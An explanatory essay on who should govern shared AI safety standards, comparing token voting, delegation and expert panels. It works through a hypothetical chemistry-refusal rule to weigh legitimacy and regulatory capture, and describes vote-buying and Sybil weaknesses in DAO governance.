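# Token votes, delegates and expert panels in governing shared AI safety standards: legitimacy and capture

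## What is a shared AI safety standard, and which decisions about it must someone make?

A shared AI safety standard is a set of rules or tests for acceptable AI behaviour that several developers or users apply and that none of them controls alone. Most of the written rules behind today's AI systems are not shared. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, notes that Anthropic issued a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. OpenAI has an equivalent document, the Model Spec. Each company writes its own text and can change it on its own authority. When several companies apply the same text, no single company can hold that authority. It could go instead to holders of voting tokens, delegates who cast votes for others, or appointed panels of experts.

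Authority over even one rule consists of several decision rights. Each is a recognised power to make one kind of decision, and different people can hold different rights.

### One chemistry rule

Suppose a rule says that an AI assistant must refuse a chemistry question when the answer would give real help to someone who wants to make a poison gas. Hardly anyone would vote against that rule, but problems arise when someone has to apply it.

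Someone must put the rule on the agenda, and someone must draft it, which includes deciding whether "real help" covers facts found in any school textbook. Someone must also set the threshold for refusing. Suppose the assistant's filter gives each question a danger score and refuses those above a cut-off, and users ask a million chemistry questions a day, of which 100 are truly dangerous. A strict cut-off stops 95 of the 100 but also refuses 20,000 harmless questions; a looser one stops 70 and refuses 1,000 harmless questions. Choosing the looser cut-off means the assistant answers 25 more dangerous questions each day and spares users 19,000 needless refusals. A chemist can estimate how much damage those 25 answers might do, but whether the trade is worth making is a value judgment, and whoever sets the cut-off makes it.

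Approval gives the rule force, but someone must then interpret it in hard cases, such as when a toxicology student asks how nerve agents act on the body or a farmer asks which two pesticides must never share a tank. Whoever interprets the rule decides what it means in daily use, and a run of strict or lenient rulings can change a standard more than a formal amendment would. Someone must also have the power to suspend the rule or the system within hours, for example if a user discovers on a Saturday night that a simple rewording gets past the filter, or if the filter starts blocking nurses at a poison-control centre. Amending the text is less urgent and can wait for evidence. Finally, someone must have the right to appoint and remove the people who make all these decisions.

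### Tokens, delegates and panels

Token voting comes from blockchains. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly and update by agreement, so no single operator can change it unnoticed. Some blockchains also store and run programs called smart contracts. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that puts its rules and votes into smart contracts. Its members hold governance tokens, which are tradable digital units that carry votes. Under the usual method, token-weighted voting, each token counts as one vote, so a person with 1,000 tokens outvotes 900 people with one token each. DAOs have run systems worth billions of dollars for more than a decade, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the links between crypto and AI.

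A token holder with no time to study proposals can assign votes to a delegate and take them back later. In a liquid democracy, each voter can vote directly or delegate, sometimes topic by topic, and delegates can pass the votes on to other delegates. An expert panel, which doesn't need a blockchain, is a committee whose members are chosen for their knowledge of a field and have the power to advise on rules, draft them, approve them or block them.

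A quorum is the minimum participation that makes a result count. With 10 million tokens and a quorum of 4 percent, 400,000 tokens must vote, and just over 200,000 of them, or 2 percent of the total, can then carry a proposal. A time-lock is a waiting period before a decision takes effect, which gives people a chance to spot a mistake or an attack. Many DAOs also have a security council, a small body with emergency powers. Allen and colleagues describe these councils as multi-signature wallets (accounts that work only when enough keyholders sign) with the power to overturn votes.

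Systems differ in what happens after a successful vote. On the blockchains Tezos and Polkadot, the result changes the code automatically. The Bitcoin and Ethereum communities may use votes to coordinate, but people then have to carry out the result, and no program forces them to. Many DAOs combine the two approaches by voting on a free off-chain platform and executing the result through smart contracts. A vote on the chemistry rule would be closer to the Bitcoin case, because it would change only the rule's text, and a developer would still have to change a model or a filter.

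### Consensus Sentry as a specimen

One published design brings all three kinds of decider to AI safety rules. Consensus Sentry's *Decentralized AI Guardrails* (2024), a white paper, describes a blockchain that stores the rules and software that turns them into filters on what AI systems produce. The chemistry rule would pass through seven steps:

1. A community member proposes the rule with a justification and implementation details, and puts down a deposit of tokens to discourage spam.
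2. A technical committee, a rotating group of technical experts, reviews the proposal for feasibility and for fit with the system.
3. The community discusses and refines it.
4. The refined proposal becomes a technical specification.
5. Token holders vote, directly or through delegates.
6. Smart contracts deploy the approved rule to the filters.
7. Monitoring of the rule's effects informs later changes.

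Experts in fields such as ethics and law advise on how well a rule would work, and the votes of people with demonstrated expertise count for more. Voting power grows with the square root of a person's tokens. More important rules need a higher quorum, and time-locks, gradual roll-out and an "emergency override" guard against malicious proposals.

This is a small project's proposal, and there is no evidence that any AI developer has adopted it. Consensus Sentry's About page lists a team of three, while a company profile on the same site lists 11 to 50 employees, unnamed government clients and a partner institute. Nothing outside the site confirms these claims, and only the founder appears in both staff lists. Consensus Sentry's web page *Decentralized Governance for AI Safety* describes a different procedure, with four steps, no technical committee, another name for the token and another blockchain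 for the votes. The project therefore provides no evidence of how token governance works. The proposal is still useful because it combines most of the devices that DAOs use in one document, and because a reader can check it against the list of decisions that the chemistry rule required.

| Decision | Who takes it in the white paper |
|---|---|
| Proposing | Any community member who puts down a deposit |
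| Drafting | The proposer at first; nobody named for the final specification |
| Setting the threshold | Nobody named |
| Approving | Token holders and their delegates |
| Interpreting hard cases | Software; nobody named to hear a dispute |
| Suspending in an emergency | An override with no named holder |
| Amending | The same procedure as for a new rule |
| Appointing the deciders | Holders pick their own delegates; nobody named for the committee or the domain experts |

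The gaps include important decisions. In the white paper, a "rule interpretation engine" converts each abstract rule into a working filter, and a specialised AI model assesses the nuanced violations. Somebody has to choose that model, write its instructions and set the score at which it refuses. No step of the procedure puts these choices to a vote, although in the chemistry example they determine what happens to 19,000 harmless questions a day. Consensus Sentry's *Comprehensive AI Guardrail Features* advertises "customizable safety thresholds" without naming who customises them. If each developer sets its own, two developers can apply the same rule and refuse quite different questions, which leaves little of the standard shared.

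The technical committee's power is also vague. The committee reviews feasibility, but the white paper does not specify whether a bad review ends a proposal. If it does, the committee can veto any proposal before token holders see it, and nobody has explained who appoints its members. Under the sliding quorum, someone must also judge how important a rule is before anyone knows how many votes it needs, and nobody has explained who makes that judgment.

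### What makes a developer comply

In the white paper's sample code, a developer's program sends a piece of text to Consensus Sentry, which approves or rejects it. The developer's program then decides what to show the user, so a developer who dislikes the chemistry rule can ignore the answer or delete the request. Winning a vote on a rule therefore doesn't by itself bind developers to it. A standard can bind them through voluntary adoption, contract, procurement, law or program code.

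Adoption is usually voluntary at present. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with the White House in 2026. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists their commitments, including an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These standards cover each company's own controls, so they do not automatically create a common rulebook. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the whole arrangement as voluntary, but also reports a White House warning that notifying the government of security incidents "is not optional". Britain's King Charles III launched the gentler Dumfries House Principles with AI companies in December 2026. They call for developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The National's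 *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

A contract is firmer, because a developer that breaks the rules of a membership or licence agreement can be expelled or sued by the other side. A standards body planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might work this way. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three companies were working on it (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Their model is FINRA, the self-regulator of US brokers, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* adds that they intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. On those terms, the body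 could bind only the companies that chose to join.

Governments can use procurement to give companies a financial reason to follow a standard. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing. AI companies, research organisations and petitioners with 100,000 signatures would submit constitutions for AI models. The council would select three, and a company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models to one of them. A company could still refuse and forgo the contracts, though Frazier expects few to do so. The government's AI testing centre (CAISI) would evaluate how models trained under each constitution perform, and could reconvene the council if a constitution became inadequate. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*,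 notes that CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Frazier's proposal describes drafting, approval and review in more detail than the Consensus Sentry white paper does.

Law removes that choice for companies within its reach. The EU AI Act requires conformity assessments before deployment, and European data protection authorities can impose fines. But Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, argue that all such instruments depend on four conditions: the law must have an identifiable person or organisation to address, someone must be able to detect violations, some authority must have jurisdiction, and that person or organisation must be able to change how the system behaves.

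AI systems without a central operator can break these conditions in two ways. In what Hu and Rong call an "accountability gap", nobody can find a responsible party, for instance because an anonymous developer altered a freely downloadable model and runs it on rented computers around the world. In an "incapacitation gap", the responsible party is known but cannot stop the system. Hu and Rong's example is Tornado Cash, a program on Ethereum that hides who paid whom. It kept running after a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison in 2024.

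Hu and Rong correctly conclude that punishment had no effect on the running code, but they also cite research showing that sanctions cut Tornado Cash's traffic sharply because intermediaries complied. A law behind the chemistry rule might have similar partial success against altered models, through the sites that host them. The gaps hardly arise for the assistants of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, because a court can find their owners.

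Where no such owner exists, Hu and Rong would enforce the standard with program code that prevents forbidden actions from executing. Under ERC-8183, a draft standard for commerce between AI agents on Ethereum, an evaluator must attest to the work before payment for a job is released. Such code binds only the agents that use it, and agents can move to a more permissive blockchain. Someone must also still draft the rules, set the threshold and make appointments. Hu and Rong concede that such code gives power to whoever designs it, often with less democratic accountability than a regulator has.

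### Explored, but not in practice

Allen and colleagues conclude that people have explored community governance of alignment, the effort to make models act on human values, but have not put it into practice. They think communities could usefully weigh in on the data for the later stages of training, on a model's values and on the safety thresholds it must meet before release. They would leave low-level choices about a model's architecture to engineers, and they expect the technical content of safety testing to limit community control of that testing too.

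The trials so far have not handed over decisions. According to *Positive Alignment*, OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people and changed parts of its Model Spec where the public disagreed with it. But it rejected some proposals as too risky, such as those on custom political content and erotica. In the terms of the chemistry rule, the public could propose changes, but OpenAI kept the right to approve them. In AI projects that do run on tokens, Allen and colleagues found votes on network settings and the distribution of rewards, but not on the models themselves.

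They give several reasons. Public opinion shifts, participants are rarely a fair sample, and nobody has a good way to add up views on polarising questions. Technical complexity can drive ordinary voters away and leave a small expert minority in charge. Legal liability for a crowd-governed system is unclear. Enforcement is the obstacle peculiar to AI. A DAO's vote can change the DAO's own code, but it cannot directly change an AI model, which sits outside the blockchain. Allen and colleagues suggest that developers could deposit money and lose it unless they prove that they trained a model as the vote required. The methods for proving this lag far behind what the most advanced models would need. Only testing can show whether the finished model refuses the dangerous chemistry question, even if the proof of training is perfect.

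This limits how far the experience of blockchain organisations applies to AI standards. Their records are good evidence of how token holders and delegates behave when votes control real money and code, but they give little reason to think an AI company would obey the result.

Established AI companies also have limited commercial incentive to cede control without regulatory pressure or some competitive advantage, according to Allen and colleagues' survey, dated 21 August 2026. Less than four weeks later, as public alarm about AI was rising, OpenAI confirmed the plan for a shared standards body that the companies would set up themselves.

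## What would make these decisions legitimate, and what would count as capture?

Suppose the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning adopts the chemistry rule, and a small developer outside the three companies thinks the cut-off is wrong. The developer might comply because it fears losing customers, but legitimacy is involved only if it complies because it accepts that the body is entitled to settle the question.

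*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes issuing rules and penalizing those who break them or rewarding those who follow them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has this right. A survey can measure this belief but can't show that it is correct, since people might trust a token vote only because nobody has noticed that one company controls most of the accounts. Belief still matters in practice, because a voluntary standard works only while developers accept it.

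The right to rule gives people a reason to comply that doesn't depend on liking the rule. Buchanan and Keohane compare it to joining a club, where a member who has agreed to the rules has a reason to follow even the silly ones. A developer who would have chosen a looser threshold might likewise apply the strict one because of who set it and how. If developers had no such reason, each would reopen the decision whenever it disliked the result, and the industry would return to separate rulebooks.

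Legitimacy is also a lower standard than justice. Buchanan and Keohane think it self-defeating to support only perfectly just institutions, because people disagree about what justice requires and progress towards it needs working institutions. Someone who judges a body legitimate but flawed should try to reform it before trying to get rid of it.

### By the people, for the people, with the people

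The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two grounds for legitimacy. Input legitimacy depends on citizens' participation and on how responsive those in power are to them. Output legitimacy depends on how well the policy works. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt argues that this distinction leaves out the process between input and output, which she calls throughput. She describes input as participation by the people, output as effectiveness for the people, and throughput as a process with the people.

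Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge throughput legitimacy by accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. The chemistry rule's input legitimacy would depend on whether nurses, farmers and developers had any influence over it. Its throughput legitimacy would depend on whether the rule-makers published their test data and answered objections, and its output legitimacy on how many dangerous questions the filter stopped and how many harmless ones it refused.

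Schmidt and Wood argue that a corrupt procedure can discredit a popular vote or a successful policy, but a careful one can't make up for a bad result or an absent public. This sets throughput, the quality of the procedure, apart from results and participation, which scholars often assume can compensate for each other. Schmidt and Wood concede much of the objection that focusing on procedure can crowd out results and participation, and they warn against using their four criteria as a checklist. For example, opening the hearings to more groups might just bring in more businesses.

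Token votes and delegation are justified mainly by input legitimacy, and expert panels mainly by output legitimacy. The case for panels rests on the disputed assumption that people who know more decide better. But the output of a safety rule can be very hard to observe. Suppose the chemistry rule prevents one poison attack every ten years. Even with no rule, about nine years in ten would pass without an attack, so one such year is almost no evidence that the rule works. Schmidt and Wood consider throughput legitimacy indispensable in this situation, where results are uncertain in the short term and voters are far from the administrators.

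### Institutions that no electorate controls

No electorate could dismiss a body that sets rules for AI users in a hundred countries. Buchanan and Keohane considered the same problem with the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and rejected three simple answers.

The consent of states isn't enough to make these decisions legitimate, because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democratic states is better, but a weak state can hardly refuse to join the WTO when staying out would hurt it so much. Voters are also so far removed from international officials that their influence is nominal. Global democracy isn't available, since the world lacks the political structure and shared public it would need.

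The point about weak states applies to AI developers too. A small company that must accept a standard to sell to hospitals has not consented much more freely than a poor country that joins the WTO. Even if every developer in the world signed, that would not settle whether the standard was legitimate or show whether its users consented.

Buchanan and Keohane propose a more complex standard. They presume that a global institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, and they add three criteria:

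- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights.
- Comparative benefit: it must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do much better.
- Institutional integrity: its conduct must broadly match its own procedures and goals. They cite research by Randall Stone, who found that the IMF in the 1990s relaxed its lending standards for countries with powerful patrons.

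An institution can meet these criteria to different degrees, and one that fails a criterion may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough. The natural comparison for a shared AI standard is the rules companies already write for themselves. The standard would fail the integrity criterion if its board quietly exempted the founding companies from a threshold it enforced on everyone else.

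Outsiders would struggle to find out about such an exemption, so Buchanan and Keohane also require accountability and openness. They divide accountability into standards of conduct, information about whether officials meet them, and the power to penalize officials who don't. An institution can have all three and still answer to the wrong people. The World Bank, for example, has been highly accountable to its biggest donors, which does little for the people who live under its policies. Outsiders must therefore be able to challenge both the institution's performance and the choice of who holds it to account.

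Outsiders may reasonably presume the worst of an institution that keeps withholding what they need to judge it. Buchanan and Keohane's presumption of openness is strong but rebuttable, and AI safety does give a rule-making body some honest reasons for secrecy. For example, a list of the rewordings that get past the chemistry filter would help a poisoner. A body could withhold that list and still publish its refusal rates, its reasons for the threshold and its members' votes.

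They wrote about institutions that states create. Bernstein (2015) notes in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non state global governance* that scholars have raised the same concerns about private and mixed public-private rule-makers, and Keohane later adapted the criteria to places without strong government or genuine democratic publics. Lefkowitz (2016) agrees in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that an undemocratic international institution can have some legitimacy because of the good it does. The criteria can therefore be applied to a private AI standards body, but the consent of democratic states still matters. If the three companies proceed without government oversight, as they reportedly intend, voters will lose the only way they could have influenced that body.

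### Nearly everyone is affected

Under the all-affected principle, anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, starts from the intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives.

For a long time, national borders were a rough guide to who should have a say in a decision. Goodin explains in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that people who live near each other tend to deal with each other more often, more deeply, more predictably and on a wider range of matters, so living nearby was a stand-in for being affected. He asks readers to imagine closed communities, such as Japan just before Commodore Perry's arrival, where the people a law affected, the people it bound and the people who lived nearby were all the same. He argues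 that globalisation has ended any such match, and that people abroad should have a say in a state's policies when those policies significantly affect them.

The chemistry rule affects the toxicology student, the farmer and the nurse who get refusals, as well as passengers on an underground train that somebody might attack with gas. Some of those passengers have never used an AI system, and the rule exists mainly to protect people like them. A vote among users or token holders would leave them out. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* (2025), a Harvard Law Review chapter, draws the broad conclusion that everyone should have a part in governing AI because everyone will feel its impact.

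Turning this principle into a list of voters is much harder. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether the principle covers people who are actually, probably or possibly affected. Nobody can list the passengers actually affected by a gas attack before it happens, and whether it happens may depend on the vote. If possible effects count, the list includes nearly everyone alive. Angell and Huseby also consider whether people with more at stake should have more votes. That sounds fair to the nurse, but someone would have to measure everyone's stake, and whoever did so would have great power over the result.

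A narrower rule, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to those a law binds. Applied literally to the chemistry rule, it would give a vote to the developers but not to the train passengers, so the companies that the standard is supposed to restrain would control it. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) finds difficulties even in the best version of this principle and suggests treating it as a subset of the all-affected principle.

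Goodin says explicitly that the all-affected principle covers only who should vote on matters that ought to go to a vote. It doesn't settle which matters those are, so despite its wide reach it doesn't require eight billion people to vote on a filter setting. The principle still counts against letting a panel of chemists decide alone how many needless refusals to accept for the sake of the train passengers' safety.

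People who already have votes also have a reason to keep the electorate small. Goodin recalls that Britain's middle class won the vote in the Great Reform Act of 1832 and was then in no hurry to extend it to others. Token holders would have a similar motive, because every vote given to an outsider dilutes their own.

### One delegate, four senses of representation

In practice, most affected people will need someone to represent them. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of representation, four of which matter here. A representative may be authorised, because the people she represents gave her the power to act. She may be accountable, because they can make her answer for what she did. She may resemble them, or she may act for them by serving their interests.

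Suppose 3,000 token holders hear a talk by Ana, a nurse at a poison-control centre, and assign her their votes, which they can take back at any time. Most are investors who hope the token's price will rise. Ana votes for the looser cut-off because the strict one keeps blocking her colleagues. The investors would have preferred the strict one, because a single poisoning in the news could wreck the token's price, but none of them has looked at her voting record for a year.

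The investors have authorised Ana, and she is formally accountable to them, but Buchanan and Keohane point out that accountability also requires people who are motivated to use the information they have. She isn't much like the investors, and on this vote she doesn't act for them. She does resemble the nurses and serve their interests, but they never chose her and can't remove her.

Calling Ana "representative" therefore makes little sense without saying whom she represents and in what sense. Her closeness to nurses doesn't make her a good representative of the train passengers. She sees the blocked questions at work every day but never the 25 extra dangerous answers.

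### When influence becomes capture

Ana's vote helped her own workplace, and a critic might call that capture. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971, when he argued that industries acquire regulation and that it operates primarily for their benefit. A licensing law, for instance, can protect existing firms by keeping competitors out. Stigler also advised scholars to infer a law's true purpose from its effects, including who gains and who loses.

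Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that looking for winners makes capture far too easy to find, because almost any rule leaves somebody better off. Their example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, assured a railway president that the new federal railway commission would come to share the railways' view. Scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture, although it shows only that Olney predicted it.

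In Carpenter and Moss's definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They allow that other groups, such as unions or activists, can do the same. Anyone who claims that capture has occurred should be able to show three things:

1. An account of the public interest that is definite enough for someone to prove it wrong.
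2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the special interest.
3. Action and intent by the special interest, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Showing that someone had a motive to influence a decision, or benefited from it, doesn't meet this test. The paper accepts that the test may miss some real cases of capture, because lobbying often leaves little evidence of intent. It would be more likely to miss them in a token vote with anonymous voters.

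The public interest is the hardest part to define. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for it in statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. A private AI standards body would have no such statute, so its charter would have to state its aim. Capture could therefore begin when the charter is written. If developers write it around their own interests, later decisions can follow it fully and still serve developers rather than the public.

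Capture also comes in degrees. If a developer gets the body to adopt the looser cut-off against the public interest, the filter still stops 70 of every 100 dangerous questions, which may well be better than having no rule. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, and the sensible response is to repair the rule. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement. Loosening the filter is also what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms weaken rules that cost them money. Earlier scholars worried more about firms that wanted extra rules, such as a large developer lobbying for a safety test too expensive for its smaller rivals.

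### The witnesses, the fund and the good argument

Suppose the charter's aim is to minimise deaths and injuries from poisons, including those that occur when an assistant refuses someone who needs help. The body then replaces the strict cut-off with the looser one. A large developer benefits because its assistant refuses fewer customers. Whether this is capture depends on how the body reached its decision and on what effects the looser cut-off has.

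Perhaps the developer employs the only people who understand the filter, and they testify that the strict cut-off is unworkable. The committee's dependence on the developer is dangerous, but it isn't capture by itself, because the witnesses may be right. The evidence of capture becomes strong if independent tests later show that the strict cut-off was workable and safer, and if the developer had hidden similar results of its own. Nobody can tell honest testimony from capture without an independent test, which is a good reason to pay for one.

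Suppose instead that token holders decide, and an investment fund that owns shares in the developer buys 210,000 tokens just before the vote. If there are 10 million tokens and the quorum is 4 percent, or 400,000 tokens, the fund can carry the proposal alone at minimum turnout. Suppose also that the fund knows the looser cut-off will cause more injuries than it prevents, and that the proposal would have failed without the fund's votes. The aim, the shift and the deliberate action are all present, even if the purchase broke no rule. Carpenter and Moss's definition also requires a consistent or repeated pattern, so a single vote would be an attempt at capture that succeeded once, but the body would be captured if the fund kept its tokens and kept winning such votes.

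Now suppose an appointed panel decides. The developer's chemist brings it hospital records of patients whose treatment was delayed because an assistant refused to answer a nurse's question. The chemist calculates that the strict cut-off injures more people than the looser one would. The panel publishes the figures and asks two toxicologists with no ties to the industry to repeat the calculation. They get the same answer, and the panel changes the cut-off.

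The developer had a motive, acted on it and got what it wanted. But this was not capture, because the decision moved policy towards the charter's aim rather than away from the public interest. If it counted as capture, a panel could avoid capture only by ignoring true evidence from interested parties.

If the calculation later turns out to be wrong but the chemist believed it, the panel made a mistake. The charge of capture returns if the chemist left out contrary records, because the developer may have knowingly misled the panel. Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to what James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which regulators gradually absorb an industry's assumptions. A change in expert opinion counts as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately brought it about for their own benefit.

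### Four tests for any arrangement

A rule-making body's charter, membership list and voting record are enough to begin checking how exposed it is to capture, long before anyone can measure its results.

- Who may take part? The answer should cover affected people who have neither a vote nor a hearing, such as the train passengers.
- Who can remove the deciders? It also matters whether those people see the record and have ever used the power.
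- Are the reasons public? Outsiders need the evidence and the objections as well as the decision, with exceptions only for details that would help an attacker.
- Can those who gain from a decision buy or appoint the deciders? If they can, someone should compare the decisions with the body's stated aim, because the opportunity alone doesn't prove capture.

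## Should holding a token give someone a say over AI behaviour?

Governance tokens are for sale, so anyone who stands to gain from a safety rule can buy votes on it. This seems a good reason to keep tokens out of a shared AI safety standard, but token voting has serious defenders, and the political scientist Andrew Hall has applied their case directly to AI.

Hall argues in VentureBeat that users, rather than companies or governments, should set a model's central guardrails, the limits that apply to every customised version of it. AI companies have already asked representative samples of the public for advice. Hall welcomes these trials, but he thinks they cost a lot and that participants have too little at stake to study the issues properly. Each group also meets only once, so later groups don't benefit from what it learned. He would tie votes to tokens that people can also spend on computing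 time, encourage holders to delegate to experts, and require the company to follow the results. No tech platform had tried this when he wrote.

The case for token voting assumes that holders lose money when they decide badly, that the blockchain makes votes public and carries out the results, that fake identities are useless when votes cost money, and that a stable electorate decides better with practice.

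Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has doubted the case for token voting for years. In 2021, according to ForkLog, he objected that token holders are unequal and have the wrong incentives, and that attackers can buy votes. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) reports that he still considers it inefficient and vulnerable to capture.

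### Holders lose money, but other people get hurt

The first premise has some force in finance. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MakerDAO, the organisation behind a digital currency called DAI. Holders of its MKR token vote on which assets may back the currency and how much debt the system may take on. If they allow too much risk, DAI becomes unstable and MKR loses value, so those who voted for the risk bear at least part of the loss.

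The chemistry rule is different, because most of the harm from a bad cut-off falls on people who own no tokens. Suppose an investor holds $10,000 of tokens in the body that sets the rule. The looser cut-off would please developers and raise the token's price by 10 percent, but it would also add a 1 percent chance of a gas attack that makes the tokens worthless. Her tokens would then be worth $10,890 on average (99 percent of $11,000), so she would vote for the looser cut-off if she cared only about money. The number of people the attack would kill doesn't affect this calculation, because she can't lose more than her tokens are worth.

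The price gives some warning, which is why the investors behind Ana, the nurse, would have preferred the strict cut-off. But it reacts only to harm that buyers hear about and connect with the rule. It probably won't change when a patient's treatment starts late because an assistant refused to answer a nurse's question.

Consensus Sentry's design gives holders another reason to please developers. Developers would pay for safety checks in tokens, and the system would destroy some of those tokens, so heavier use should raise the price. A rule that drives developers away would therefore cost holders money, even if it saved lives. Hall's tokens, which also buy computing time, would at least give votes to people who use the assistant and are affected by its refusals. But the heaviest users would probably have the most votes, and the train passengers would still have none.

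Holders can also get rid of the financial risk and keep the vote. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), describes a November 2023 attack on Indexed Finance, a portfolio-management project that had lost most of its following. Over ten hours, an attacker bought tokens, proposed to take control of the DAO's funds, voted for the proposal and sold the tokens. Other users narrowly outvoted the attacker.

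An attacker can buy tokens and bet against them at the same time. *Votes as buy orders*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, explains that selling the same token short offsets any loss from a fall in its price, while the attacker keeps the votes. Balietti and colleagues point to a worse version, in which a trader bets that the price will fall and then votes for something harmful to make it fall. If token holders voted on an AI safety standard, that trader would profit from a rule's failure.

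### Public votes can still be hard to read

In shareholder votes at ordinary companies, some votes go uncounted, and it can be unclear who may vote with a share that its owner has lent out. *A Review of DAO Governance* (2025) notes that blockchain voting can fix such problems. Anyone can check the count, and a smart contract can carry out the result without waiting for a board of directors.

A public record helps only if people can understand it. Many DAO members vote through a website called Tally. Between 30 April and 19 August 2021, a bug there turned votes against a proposal into votes in favour, according to Feichtinger and colleagues. The wrong votes were visible on a public blockchain throughout, but in a format that ordinary users struggled to read. There is no evidence that the bug changed a result.

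In May 2023, members of Tornado Cash, the program that hides who paid whom, approved a proposal that looked almost identical to an earlier one. The new version contained a function that let its author swap the approved code for malicious code and withdraw the DAO's tokens. The blockchain ran the program exactly as written, but the members had misunderstood what they were approving. Voters could make the same mistake with a chemistry rule if its text reads well and hardly any of them have tested the filter that comes with it. Automatic execution is also less useful for such a rule because it can't change a developer's model.

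The public record also lists addresses rather than people. In *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper, Born, Gati and colleagues tried to identify the top voters in four large DAOs by tracing their pseudonyms and addresses across the web. They could not identify about a third of these voters, so someone investigating a suspicious vote might never learn who won it.

### Fake identities and the square root

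One person can open a thousand accounts online. If each account had one vote, that person would have a thousand votes, a simple form of what computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Token-weighted voting prevents this because someone with 10,000 tokens has 10,000 votes, whether they hold the tokens in one wallet (a blockchain account) or in a hundred.

The drawback is that rich people get more votes. Consensus Sentry's square-root formula shrinks that advantage, so a person with 10,000 tokens would have 100 votes and a person with 100 tokens would have 10. The white paper claims that having to own tokens makes multiple identities too expensive to be worthwhile. Under the square-root formula, that is wrong unless something else stops people from opening extra wallets.

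Suppose someone spreads T tokens evenly over n wallets. Each wallet then holds T/n tokens and has √(T/n) votes, so together the wallets have:

n × √(T/n) = √(nT) votes

If a wallet's votes equal the square root of its tokens, an attacker with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes from one wallet, but 1,000 by splitting them evenly across 100 wallets. Putting one token in each of 10,000 wallets gives 10,000 votes, the same as if each token carried one vote. The attacker buys no extra tokens and pays only the fees for moving them.

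Consensus Sentry calls its formula quadratic voting, and many writers on DAOs use the term the same way. In the original method, each person gets a budget of credits, and casting v votes on a question uses v² credits. With 100 credits, a nurse could cast ten votes on the chemistry rule and none on anything else, or five votes on each of four rules, so she has to decide how much each question matters to her. Under Consensus Sentry's formula, voting uses up no tokens, so a large holder has a large vote on every question.

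Both methods fail if one person can pose as several. Feichtinger and colleagues therefore list square-root weighting among the systems that become possible once a DAO checks its users' identities. Consensus Sentry's white paper includes identity systems only on its roadmap.

### An electorate that mostly stays at home

Hall's point about experience is reasonable, since people who have voted on fifty filter rules will probably understand the next one better than a newcomer would. But few token holders vote. Balietti and colleagues cite research that put average participation in DAOs at 6.3 percent, compared with 70 to 80 percent at traditional corporations. Another study they cite found that the share of eligible voters who took part had fallen over time to 1 or 2 percent.

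In 2023, an attacker tested whether anyone was still voting in Synthetify, an inactive DAO, by submitting more than 20 spam proposals over two months. Nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then hid a theft of the DAO's funds in another proposal, which Feichtinger and colleagues report passed without opposition.

Paying people to vote might raise turnout. Hall would reward holders who build a record of meaningful participation, but it is hard to decide what counts as meaningful. Consensus Sentry would pay holders in proportion to how much they participate, so the easiest way to earn the reward is to vote on everything without reading it.

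Even diligent voters need feedback to learn. Holders of a safety token could check its price every minute, but they might wait decades for good evidence about whether the chemistry filter prevents attacks. They could become experienced at predicting the price while learning little about safety.

### Who would hold the votes

Consensus Sentry says it designed its token distribution to prevent centralisation of power. Of the first 100 million tokens, 15 percent would go to the team and its advisers, 10 percent to early investors in a private sale, and 15 percent to buyers in a public sale. The remaining 60 percent would go to a community treasury, a fund for developing the ecosystem, and a reserve that makes the token easier to trade.

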